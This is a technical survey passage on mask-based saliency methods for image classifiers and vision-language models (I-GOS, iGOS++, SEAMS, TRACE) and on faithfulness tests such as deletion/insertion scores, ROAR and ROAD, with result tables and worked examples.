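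Like I-GOS, iGOS++ follows averaged gradients. The path runs towards the blurred baseline for the deletion terms and towards the full photograph for the insertion terms. Where I-GOS's line search tests each step on the unscaled mask alone, iGOS++ tests it on the average over the scaled masks, so the step direction and the test are now based on the same function. Each trial step therefore requires a series of images, which Khorram and colleagues give as the main reason for the method's longer running time.

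BTV stands for bilateral total variation, a smoothness penalty that takes the photograph's edges into account:

BTV(P) = Σᵤ exp(−∇I(u)²/σ²) × |∇P(u)|^β.

Here ∇P(u) is the change in the mask at pixel u, and ∇I(u) is the change in the photograph there. Where the photograph has a uniform colour, the exponential is 1 and any change in the mask receives the full penalty. At an edge, the exponential is close to 0, so a change in the mask adds almost no penalty. The mask therefore tends to stay constant within a part of an object and change at its outline.

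The value of σ determines what counts as an edge. A colour difference equal to σ reduces the weight to 0.37, and a difference of 3σ reduces it to about 0.0001. Khorram and colleagues set σ to 0.01, so even very faint edges count if colour values run from 0 to 1.

This penalty carries the same risk as XRAI's segments, that the map follows an outline in the photograph that the network doesn't use.

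### What each part contributes

Khorram and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and computed deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better) on ResNet50. These are the results for masks of 28 by 28 cells.

| Version | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.1059 | 0.5986 |
| Insertion objective only | 0.1321 | 0.7231 |
| I-GOS with the insertion term simply added | 0.2037 | 0.5103 |
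| iGOS++ without noise | 0.0904 | 0.7108 |
| iGOS++ with a fixed step size | 0.1052 | 0.7060 |
| iGOS++ without BTV | 0.0813 | 0.6825 |
| Full iGOS++ | 0.0929 | 0.7284 |

Adding the insertion term to a single mask's objective gives the worst result in both columns, with an insertion score of 0.5103 against 0.7284 for the full method. This is surprising because the toy example suggests that the added term should help. Khorram and colleagues attribute the result to the search, not the objective. They argue that the two terms work against each other, so the search for a single mask gets stuck at a poor solution, and that using separate masks helps it escape.

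They support this with a test on 500 images. With typical penalty weights, iGOS++ brought h(M) − h(1 − M) down to −0.649, while the simple version reached only −0.374, even though it minimizes that expression directly. The comparison is not quite even, because these figures leave out the penalties. iGOS++ has four score terms and the simple version has two, so the same penalties carry less relative weight in iGOS++, and its masks may be larger.

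The simple version also does much better with fine masks. At 224 by 224, it scores 0.0322 on deletion and 0.6175 on insertion, both better than I-GOS. Its insertion score is still well below the full method's 0.7261, but its sharp drop in performance seems specific to the coarser mask.

At 28 by 28, optimising insertion alone achieves almost the same insertion score as the complete method. The complete method's main benefit at this resolution is a better deletion score, 0.0929 instead of 0.1321. At 224 by 224, optimising insertion alone achieves an insertion score of only 0.6192, so the complete method matters more there.

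Leaving out BTV improves deletion scores and worsens insertion scores, as did leaving out the smoothness penalty of I-GOS in Qi and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that smoothness helps against adversarial masks. The ablation has no version with ordinary total variation, so it does not show whether following edges also helps. The evidence for that is visual, from the tiger beetle image, where masks made with the ordinary penalty remained scattered.

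The insertion score was a fairly independent check on I-GOS, since I-GOS optimised its masks only to lower the model's class score. iGOS++ optimises both quantities that the deletion and insertion tests measure, so good results on them are weaker evidence that it is faithful.

iGOS++ is also much slower than I-GOS. On one graphics card, it took 16.67 seconds per image for a 28 by 28 mask and 12.25 seconds for a 224 by 224 mask. I-GOS took about 1.5 seconds for either size, using faster code than in the earlier six-second timing. Khorram and colleagues report that iGOS++ has the same weakness as I-GOS on low-confidence and wrong predictions.

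### Ranking pixels instead of choosing an area

iGOS++ still requires the user to choose a weight for the area penalty. In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, removed this choice by searching for an order in which to reveal the pixels.

Their program gives each pixel a priority and turns the priorities into 20 masks of increasing area, each roughly containing the smaller ones. To make each mask, it subtracts a threshold from every priority and applies a function that pushes the results towards 0 or 1. It picks the thresholds so that the areas are evenly spaced. The objective is the sum of the class scores over all the masks. It has no area penalty because the size of each mask is fixed, so the search can raise the total only by giving higher priority to the pixels that support the class.

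I-GOS scales the whole mask evenly, so its intermediate images are blurred everywhere, while each region in Singh and Namboodiri's images is either almost fully visible or almost fully hidden.

Singh and Namboodiri compared their method with integrated gradients on small images. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, their method had the better insertion score, 0.677 against 0.543, and the better deletion score, 0.151 against 0.273. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients had the better insertion score, 0.899 against 0.808, but a much worse deletion score. They compared their maps with those of iGOS++ only by eye, so it is unclear which of those two methods is more faithful.

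### From a class score to a written answer

Vision-language models answer questions about images in free text, so they have no single class score for a mask to lower, and much of an answer may have little to do with the image. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) adapts iGOS++ to these models by first choosing the words that depend on the image.

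For each token aₜ of the answer, the program compares the token's probability with the real image and with a completely blurred one:

LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | question, earlier tokens, image) − log P(aₜ | question, earlier tokens, blurred image).

This is a log-likelihood ratio. The program keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and sums their log probabilities to get the score to be explained. It always leaves out the first token, which often determines the sentence's structure.

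One of their examples is the answer "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Suppose that blurring the picture lowers the probability of "Leon" from 0.8 to 0.1. The log-ratio is then log 8, or about 2.1. The next token, "ardo", is easy to guess after "Leon". If its probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, its log-ratio is about 0.02, and the program ignores it. Words such as "painting" and "by" are also easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

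On MMVP, a set of questions about images that one widely used image encoder confuses, selecting tokens gave an insertion score of 0.811, compared with 0.784 when using the probability of the whole answer. On CV-Bench, another set of visual questions, the two approaches were practically equal.

Xing and colleagues also returned to a single mask, with this objective:

h(M) − h(1 − M) + λ₁ × Σᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + λ₂ × e^(−γt) × ‖1 − M‖₂ + λ₃ × BTV(M).

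Here h is the new score and t is the number of steps taken so far. The λ₂ term is convex, so it has no local dips where a search could get stuck, and it is lowest when the mask hides nothing. The program starts with this term at full strength and gradually reduces it, so that the search begins on a somewhat smoother problem. This technique is called graduated non-convexity.

Adding the term with weight 0.1 raised the insertion score on MMVP slightly, from 0.794 to 0.811, but left it unchanged on the other two sets of questions. A weight of 1 lowered the MMVP score to 0.705.

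A single mask worked nearly as well as separate masks here, although it failed badly in the coarse iGOS++ ablation. On CV-Bench, separate masks scored 0.383 on deletion and 0.975 on insertion, against 0.402 and 0.965 for the single mask. Separate masks took 19.1 seconds per question, and the single mask took 7.4. The single mask seems a reasonable choice unless small differences in score matter.

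The table compares the method with Grad-CAM on MMVP for three models. Scores are rescaled so that the blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1.

| Model | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, mask method | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, mask method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.679 | 0.366 | 0.441 | 0.811 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.341 | 0.305 | 0.501 | 0.778 |
| Cambrian | 0.416 | 0.375 | 0.513 | 0.657 |

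The mask method had the best scores on every model and question set in the comparison, though on LLaVA-1.5 a method designed for transformers came close, with 0.401 and 0.805 on MMVP. These results cover only the questions where the picture clearly affected the answers of all three models, which were 35% of MMVP. The restriction makes sense because a mask cannot lower a score that does not depend on the image, but it also means that the method is of little use for many questions. For about a quarter of the MMVP questions, LLaVA-1.5's answer lost less than 30% of its probability when the picture was completely blurred.

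Xing and colleagues then sorted 100 examples by whether the answer was correct and whether the highlighted region made sense to them. Some correct answers came with irrelevant regions. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 counted objects correctly while the map highlighted something else. Cambrian did well on counting questions, but its maps often highlighted places that a person would not expect. Models also sometimes gave wrong answers even though the map highlighted the right region, especially on questions about spatial relations or reasoning.

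A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the relevant part of a picture. It is harder to tell how often models answer correctly without using that part, because the sample was small and the judgements were subjective. An odd-looking map can also mean that the mask search failed, so each example would need the same check as an I-GOS mask.

The same maps hardly agreed with records of where people look when answering questions about pictures. The overlap was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation was about −0.2. Xing and colleagues do not treat this as an error, because a model may well use different parts of an image than a person does.

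The choice of image encoder affected the maps more than the size of the language model. The maps for LLaVA-OneVision looked similar with 0.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The effect of size was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), but this does not prove that size makes no difference.

### Pixels that are enough: SEAMS

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, which drops the deletion objective and looks for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve an output. The output can be a class probability or the list of numbers with which a network represents the whole image, so the method can also explain networks that do not classify anything.

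In SEAMS, a mask value of 1 marks a pixel as evidence. The program replaces the other pixels with a mixture of two images, a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a distractor, which is another copy that it has rotated, warped and recoloured. If g is the output to preserve and I the photograph, the program minimises

average of ‖g(composite image) − g(I)‖² + 2α,

where α is a budget that sets the mask's average value before the program cuts off values above 1. The search adjusts both the mask and the budget. Because the average is fixed at any moment, raising one pixel's value lowers the share left for the others, and most values end up close to 0 or 1. The program also crops, rotates and recolours the composite image at random, so that the mask has to work under many small changes.

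For a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The SEAMS mask for "ice cream" highlighted the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" highlighted the brown drizzle. Each mask was limited to about 1.5% of the image.

Searching for sufficient pixels has the opposite bias to deletion. When a photograph contains several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few, because these are enough to preserve the output. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct, which it is under their definition. But someone who thinks the mask shows everything that affects the prediction would wrongly conclude that the other strawberries do not matter.

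Whether the marked pixels are sufficient also depends on what fills the rest of the image. Over ten images, the class probability averaged 0.934 when the marked pixels were surrounded by a blurred copy of the image and 0.682 when they were surrounded by plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, it fell from 1.000 with the blurred copy to 0.261 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the marked pixels were enough only together with the blurred surroundings.

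They compared SEAMS with iGOS++ and integrated gradients in several ways. These are the average class probabilities, in per cent, for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In the last three rows, the program filled the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours.

| Test | Integrated gradients | iGOS++ | SEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important pixels removed first, constant fill (higher is better) | 54.0 | 59.3 | 68.1 |
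| Only the top 10% of pixels kept (higher is better) | 51.0 | 42.8 | 74.2 |
| Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | 83.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) | 51.2 | 27.4 | 39.7 |

Each method scores best on at least one test. The tests in the first two rows favour maps that identify a sufficient set of pixels, which is what SEAMS optimises. iGOS++ does best in the last row, probably because it also searches for pixels whose removal destroys the prediction, and hiding only one strawberry out of ten would not do that.

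A control experiment casts doubt on the large lead in the second row. On a smaller transformer, keeping a random 10% of the pixels gave an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for integrated gradients. The filling procedure can reconstruct much of the picture from evenly scattered pixels, so the test partly measures how well the kept pixels are spread. However, SEAMS beat the random map by a wider margin on another network, 67.7% to 43.9%.

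Trędowicz and colleagues also conclude that different networks rely on different evidence. Masks for the smaller transformer and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, overlapped by 0.13, while repeated runs on the same network overlapped by about 0.6. But the masks worked fairly well when exchanged. The transformer's masks gave 58.8% on the transformer and 53.6% on ConvNeXt. A photograph may contain several sufficient sets of pixels, in which case a small overlap does not show that one network ignores what the other uses.

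In the main comparison, SEAMS took 49.4 seconds per image, iGOS++ about 22 and integrated gradients 1.2. With 50 steps instead of 500, SEAMS took 4.9 seconds and did better at keeping the top 10%, scoring 79.6% instead of 73.1% on a sample of 100 images. Longer searches produce smaller masks, which leave more of that 10% without a meaningful ranking.

### Searching over regions

Region-search methods divide the image into perhaps 64 regions of similar-looking pixels and run the network on different combinations of them, without using gradients. The basic version, Greedy, starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. This takes about 4,100 network runs per image, and a faster variant, PhaseWin, takes roughly 1,500 to 2,200.

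Greedy has trouble with the two-part object from the beginning. Neither part raises the score on its own, so the first step has no reason to choose either of them. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, propose two ways to start the search with a combination. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tests promising pairs of groups. TRACE looks directly for the best set of a fixed size, such as eight regions:

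1. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions and run the network on each.
2. Keep the seven sets with the highest scores.
3. Make the regions that occur often in these sets more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best set found.

This takes at most 160 runs of the network, plus a few more to order the regions. The user can use the set as the final mask or pass it to Greedy to rank the remaining regions.

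Gu and colleagues compared these methods on correctly classified photographs, using ResNet-101 and a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They label integrated gradients "IG2", also the name of a later method, but cite the original integrated gradients paper by Sundararajan and colleagues.

| Method | Deletion, CLIP | Insertion, CLIP | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 |
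|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.219 | 0.343 | – | – |
| iGOS++ | 0.193 | 0.259 | 0.356 | 0.484 |
| Greedy | 0.046 | 0.668 | 0.130 | 0.841 |
| CoPAIR, then Greedy | 0.075 | 0.704 | 0.145 | 0.839 |
| TRACE, then Greedy | 0.072 | 0.685 | 0.142 | 0.848 |

Region search performs far better on both networks, partly because it picks regions by the same score that the insertion test measures. A better starting point usually improves insertion a little and makes deletion slightly worse.

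The low scores for iGOS++ are also suspicious. On CLIP, its insertion score is lower than that of a plain gradient map (0.339). On ResNet-101 it scores 0.484, far below the 0.73 that Khorram and colleagues obtained on ResNet50. The networks and test procedures differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the settings did not suit iGOS++.

Gu and colleagues also tested vision-language models on pictures where they had wrongly answered whether an object was present. They showed each model only the regions TRACE chose and counted how often it answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 255 of 270 cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 288 of 300. With iGOS++, the figures were 196 and 211, even though the test tried masks of every size and counted a success if any worked.

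This shows that hiding part of a picture can often correct such an answer, but the method cannot yet repair a model in use. It searches for regions that raise the probability of the correct answer, so someone has to know that answer first. The questions also have only two possible answers, and Gu and colleagues did not report how often hiding random regions of the same total size would have changed the model's answers.

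The two methods took similar amounts of time on these models. TRACE needed 15.8 seconds per question on Qwen2.5-VL and 22.3 on LLaVA-1.5, and iGOS++ needed about 22 on both. They differed much more in memory. iGOS++ has to store what it needs to compute gradients, so it used 93.9 gigabytes on LLaVA-1.5, or 18.9 with memory-saving settings, while TRACE used 13.4. TRACE also works with any model that reports the probability of its answer, including models whose internal workings the user cannot access.

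## Testing faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels

The comparisons between I-GOS, iGOS++ and their rivals rest mainly on deletion and insertion scores, which are much easier to compute than to interpret. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still reports both because they don't assume that a network relies on the region a person would mark, but it warns that they involve images unlike any the network has seen.

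### Computing the scores

For the deletion score, a program does the following:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record the probability of the class.
2. Take the pixels that the map ranks highest and replace them with the matching pixels of a baseline image.
3. Run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the photograph is left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

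To compute the insertion score, the program starts from the baseline and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formally defines the insertion score as the expected class score over the partly restored images.

Suppose a photograph has only four patches, and the map ranks them A, B, C, D. The network gives these probabilities for the class:

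| Patches replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so it adds a quarter of the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

Deletion = ¼ × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.2125

Insertion = ¼ × (0.25 + 0.65 + 0.85 + 0.9) = 0.6625

If both tests use the same baseline, a map's insertion score equals the deletion score of a map that ranks the patches in reverse order. This is because an image with only A and B restored is the same as one with only C and D deleted. In the example, a map that ranked the patches D, C, B, A would therefore have a deletion score of 0.6625.

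Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so a random map's insertion and deletion scores are equal on average. The insertion score minus the deletion score is therefore a convenient summary, because it averages zero for random maps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference to measure faithfulness. For the four patches, the difference is 0.45.

Both areas also depend on the network's initial confidence. If every probability in the example were half as large, the deletion score would fall to about 0.106, which looks like an improvement although the ranking is the same. This does not matter when two methods explain the same predictions of the same network, but it does when the networks or the images differ. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only detections that started at a similar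 strength. *Saliency-R1* (2026) instead rescales the results, using the model's outputs for the blank and original images as reference points.

This effect may have influenced the results of Petsiuk and colleagues. Insertion scores were better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but deletion scores were worse for all four methods they tested, as one would expect if ResNet50 were simply more confident. They nonetheless describe the ResNet50 scores as better, and explain this by ResNet50 being the better classifier.

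The program also needs something to put in place of the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used grey for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. They used blur for insertion because pieces of the photograph would have sharp outlines on a plain canvas, and the network might classify an oval piece as a balloon. They preferred grey for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings, so blurring it hardly lowers the score.

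### The published comparison

Khorram and colleagues published the following results for ResNet50 in 2021, averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. All the maps are 224 by 224 pixels. The results are mainly of historical interest because newer methods have since outscored iGOS++ in tests run by their own developers.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
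|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.0907 | 0.2921 | 0.201 |
| RISE | 0.1196 | 0.5637 | 0.444 |
| Older mask method | 0.0468 | 0.4962 | 0.449 |
| I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.543 |
| iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.7261 | 0.693 |

Chance plays little part in these gaps. For iGOS++, Khorram and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.00023 for deletion and 0.00097 for insertion.

Integrated gradients beats RISE on deletion but comes last on insertion. How scattered or smooth the maps are can explain both results. Integrated gradients ranks individual pixels, and the top ones tend to be scattered across the image. Replacing them damages edges and textures in many places, so the probability drops sharply early on. Restoring them on a blurred background produces isolated dots that rarely form a recognisable feature. RISE averages masks of 7 by 7 cells, so its maps consist of broad, smooth areas.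 Removing one such area may leave enough of the object for the network to recognise, while restoring it may show a whole head or wheel.

Qi and colleagues instead attribute the low insertion score to the many pixels in these maps that are irrelevant to the classification. That may be partly right, but a map could mark exactly the pixels a network uses and still score badly on insertion if those pixels are too thinly spread to form a picture.

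The test may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. It replaced pixels with blur, but Qi and colleagues made their example maps for this method with a grey baseline. If they also used grey for the maps they scored, those maps estimated the effect of a different replacement from the one tested. The I-GOS maps were made with blur, the same replacement the test used.

Neither group included a random ranking. The difference of 0.201 suggests that integrated gradients does better than chance overall, but we cannot tell from the table whether its deletion score is better than randomly scattered pixels would get.

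Scores for maps of different resolutions are not directly comparable. Each of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels, so every step removes or restores a solid block. Coarse maps score better on insertion because these blocks contain whole features, while fine maps score better on deletion because destroying a few well-placed pixels can break a feature.

| Method, 7 by 7 map | Deletion | Insertion |
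|---|---|---|
| Older mask method | 0.2259 | 0.6003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1675 | 0.6521 |
| I-GOS | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |
| iGOS++ | 0.1810 | 0.7332 |

On the same network, I-GOS's deletion score is almost four times as high at 7 by 7 as at 224 by 224. Grad-CAM's insertion score is better than that of the 224 by 224 I-GOS map, but not better than that of the 7 by 7 map. At 7 by 7, iGOS++ has a worse deletion score than both I-GOS and Grad-CAM.

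Comparing scores between publications is even riskier. Petsiuk and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.7267 for RISE on ResNet50, almost the same as the 0.7261 for iGOS++. RISE scored only 0.5637 in the tests by Qi and colleagues, who used a stronger blur, which left the network less confident at the start. The sets of photographs also differed, but the blur probably explains most of the gap.

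### When a method optimises its own test

The mask methods optimise objectives similar to the scores used to rank them. I-GOS optimises something close to the deletion score, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, and iGOS++ optimises something close to both the deletion and insertion scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* directly optimises the areas under the deletion and insertion curves.

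High scores for such methods show that the search worked, and they also show something about the network. If 6% of the pixels on a blurred background restore its confidence, those pixels are enough in that setting, however the program found them. But the scores are weak evidence that a mask method is generally more faithful than integrated gradients, which divides up the network's output along a path and doesn't look for the smallest sufficient region.

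Like mask methods, integrated gradients has a test that suits it. Sarpong and Commey point out that some researchers measure faithfulness by checking whether the attributions add up to the change in score. Integrated gradients passes this test by construction, but mask values aren't designed to add up to that change.

Khorram and colleagues grant that the deletion and insertion scores are imperfect, but defend them because they involve changing the image and observing the result, which is necessary for learning what causes the output. The pointing game does not change the image, and it scores a map on whether it finds the object even when the network has misclassified that object.

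They also argue in their defence that insertion exposes adversarial masks, which can get a nearly perfect deletion score. But insertion can reward maps that rank irrelevant background too highly, so both groups recommend reading the scores together. This is a good argument against trusting deletion alone, and it is a better reply to the charge of circularity for I-GOS than for iGOS++.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) observes that even genuine success on both tests doesn't show that the network processes the altered image in the same way as the original. For example, a network might recognise a bird from its whole outline in the full photograph, but from its beak alone when nothing else is visible. A map that highlights only the beak would then have an excellent insertion score but would misrepresent how the network recognised the bird in the full photograph.

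### Damaged images are unfamiliar

When the class score falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar look of the damaged image and not the missing evidence.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the class, and missing information accounts for only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

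### ROAR: retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues turned this experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They make a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, low accuracy probably means that the missing pixels mattered. They repeat the training five times for each method and each fraction of pixels. They also run the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest.

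The table gives the retrained networks' percentage accuracy on ImageNet and on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. If a map is good, accuracy should be low when its top pixels are removed and high when only those pixels are kept. SmoothGrad-Squared squares SmoothGrad's noisy maps before averaging them.

| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
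|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.4 | 67.6 | 14.9 | 55.9 |

In the removal test, integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking, and so did the plain gradient and guided backpropagation in most comparisons. Hooker and colleagues conclude that these methods are no better than guessing at finding the important pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found a reason in its own ROAR experiment, where the object's main features were still visible after integrated gradients' top pixels were removed.

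The other half of the table makes the conclusion less clear. When only the top 10% of pixels remained, integrated gradients did much better than random, with 62.6% accuracy on birds compared with 37.2%. Keeping only its bottom 10% gave almost the same accuracy, 60.3%. This may be because the lowest-ranked pixels have the most negative attributions, and the network can be very sensitive to those pixels too. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, so that large negative values also ranked high, integrated gradients did slightly better than random in the removal test. They gave little weight to the test that keeps pixels because it barely distinguished between the methods.

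The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier identifies a bird by its beak, although the wing would work equally well. A correct map marks the beak, but when the beak is removed, the retrained network learns to use the wing, and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are removed, which is why they test removing several different fractions of the pixels.

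ROAR measures which features contain information about the class, but a model may also use features that contain none. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration with artificial data shows this problem. Only 4 of the 16 features contained any signal, and a deliberately bad ranking put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell as soon as the first of those 12 were removed. With retraining, it held until the 4 informative features began to be removed, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features shared the same noise, and a linear model can use the features without signal to cancel it. The original model probably did depend on those features, in which case the test without retraining was right about that model.

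Mask methods do not directly optimize for ROAR, so it can serve as a check on them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were missing. Extremal perturbations, a mask method with a fixed area, was among the best methods. However, the researchers suspected that smooth maps have an advantage. When they smoothed their own method's maps, its results became similar to those of the best methods.

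### ROAD: replacing pixels more naturally

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. Replacing pixels with a fixed colour leaves a visible hole, and the hole's shape or position can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. With a correct map, the object is removed, but the retrained network can still use the hole's position to classify the image. Accuracy therefore stays high, so the map gets a bad score even though it is correct.

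The effect was large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, while a network that saw the full images reached 85%. This may help explain why both ends of the integrated gradients ranking seemed so informative in the ROAR results.

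Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the holes. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

The weights add up to 1. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves all the equations together. It also adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily detect the pattern. ROAD skips the retraining because the results look more natural.

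Rong and colleagues checked whether different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods in the same order. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Estimates from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
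| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, changing the order of removal overturned the ranking. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first and the best when the least important were. With the new estimates, it ranked first in both orders, followed by plain integrated gradients, and the squared and variance-based variants came last. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with those last two variants far ahead. ROAD took 33 seconds per method on CIFAR-10, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

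Different versions of a test can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred finished maps without using the network or the photograph, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

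Some of that improvement may be deserved, since blurring can average out noise that hid a good ranking. But that can't explain the result of another of their experiments, in which they removed pixels from bird photographs without using the network, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. With half of each image gone, ROAR accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. Lower accuracy counts as a better explanation in this test, so a random rectangle scores far better than random dots. Any method that produces compact maps, as the mask methods do by design, can benefit from this.

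Filling in missing pixels from their neighbours makes the problem worse for scattered maps, because an isolated missing pixel is easy to estimate. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each map is along with its score, but do not advise abandoning either test.

A more thorough solution is to include missing inputs in the original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked tokens. It learns to represent "no information at this position", so a test can remove a token without creating an unfamiliar input. This doesn't help with the many existing image classifiers trained without missing regions.

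### How the choice of test changes the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion and insertion depends heavily on the baseline. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how this can affect evaluations on medical images. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and compared seven kinds of map on 116 test scans, but did not include integrated gradients or the mask methods.

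They removed patches in four ways: by replacing them with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan, or by attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's calculations. The table shows deletion scores for a random ranking and three of the saliency methods. Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is related to Grad-CAM.

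| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the three methods barely differ from random, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because the black value lay far outside the range of the scans' intensities, so almost any black patch may have disrupted the network. The changes at the top of the table are less convincing, because the confidence intervals of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout overlap throughout.

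The ranking of methods can also depend on how much of the curve is measured. Under attention masking, the two leading methods tied on the full deletion curve, but gradient attention rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals, with 0.110 against 0.117. These intervals overlap too, so the lead may be due to chance.

Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while plain attention maps do not distinguish between classes. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, which produced the largest reversal. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, going from better to worse than the transformer's last-layer attention, which scored 0.407. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing which class to explain. The averaged version also treated negative gradients differently, so the class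 information may not account for the whole change.

This is a small study of one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly. Its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, but the effect of black patches is a good reason to include a random ranking in any such test.

### The same problem in text

Researchers who test explanations of language models must also choose between deleting words and replacing them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared the two for seven language models on four tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the model's original score remained. They then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

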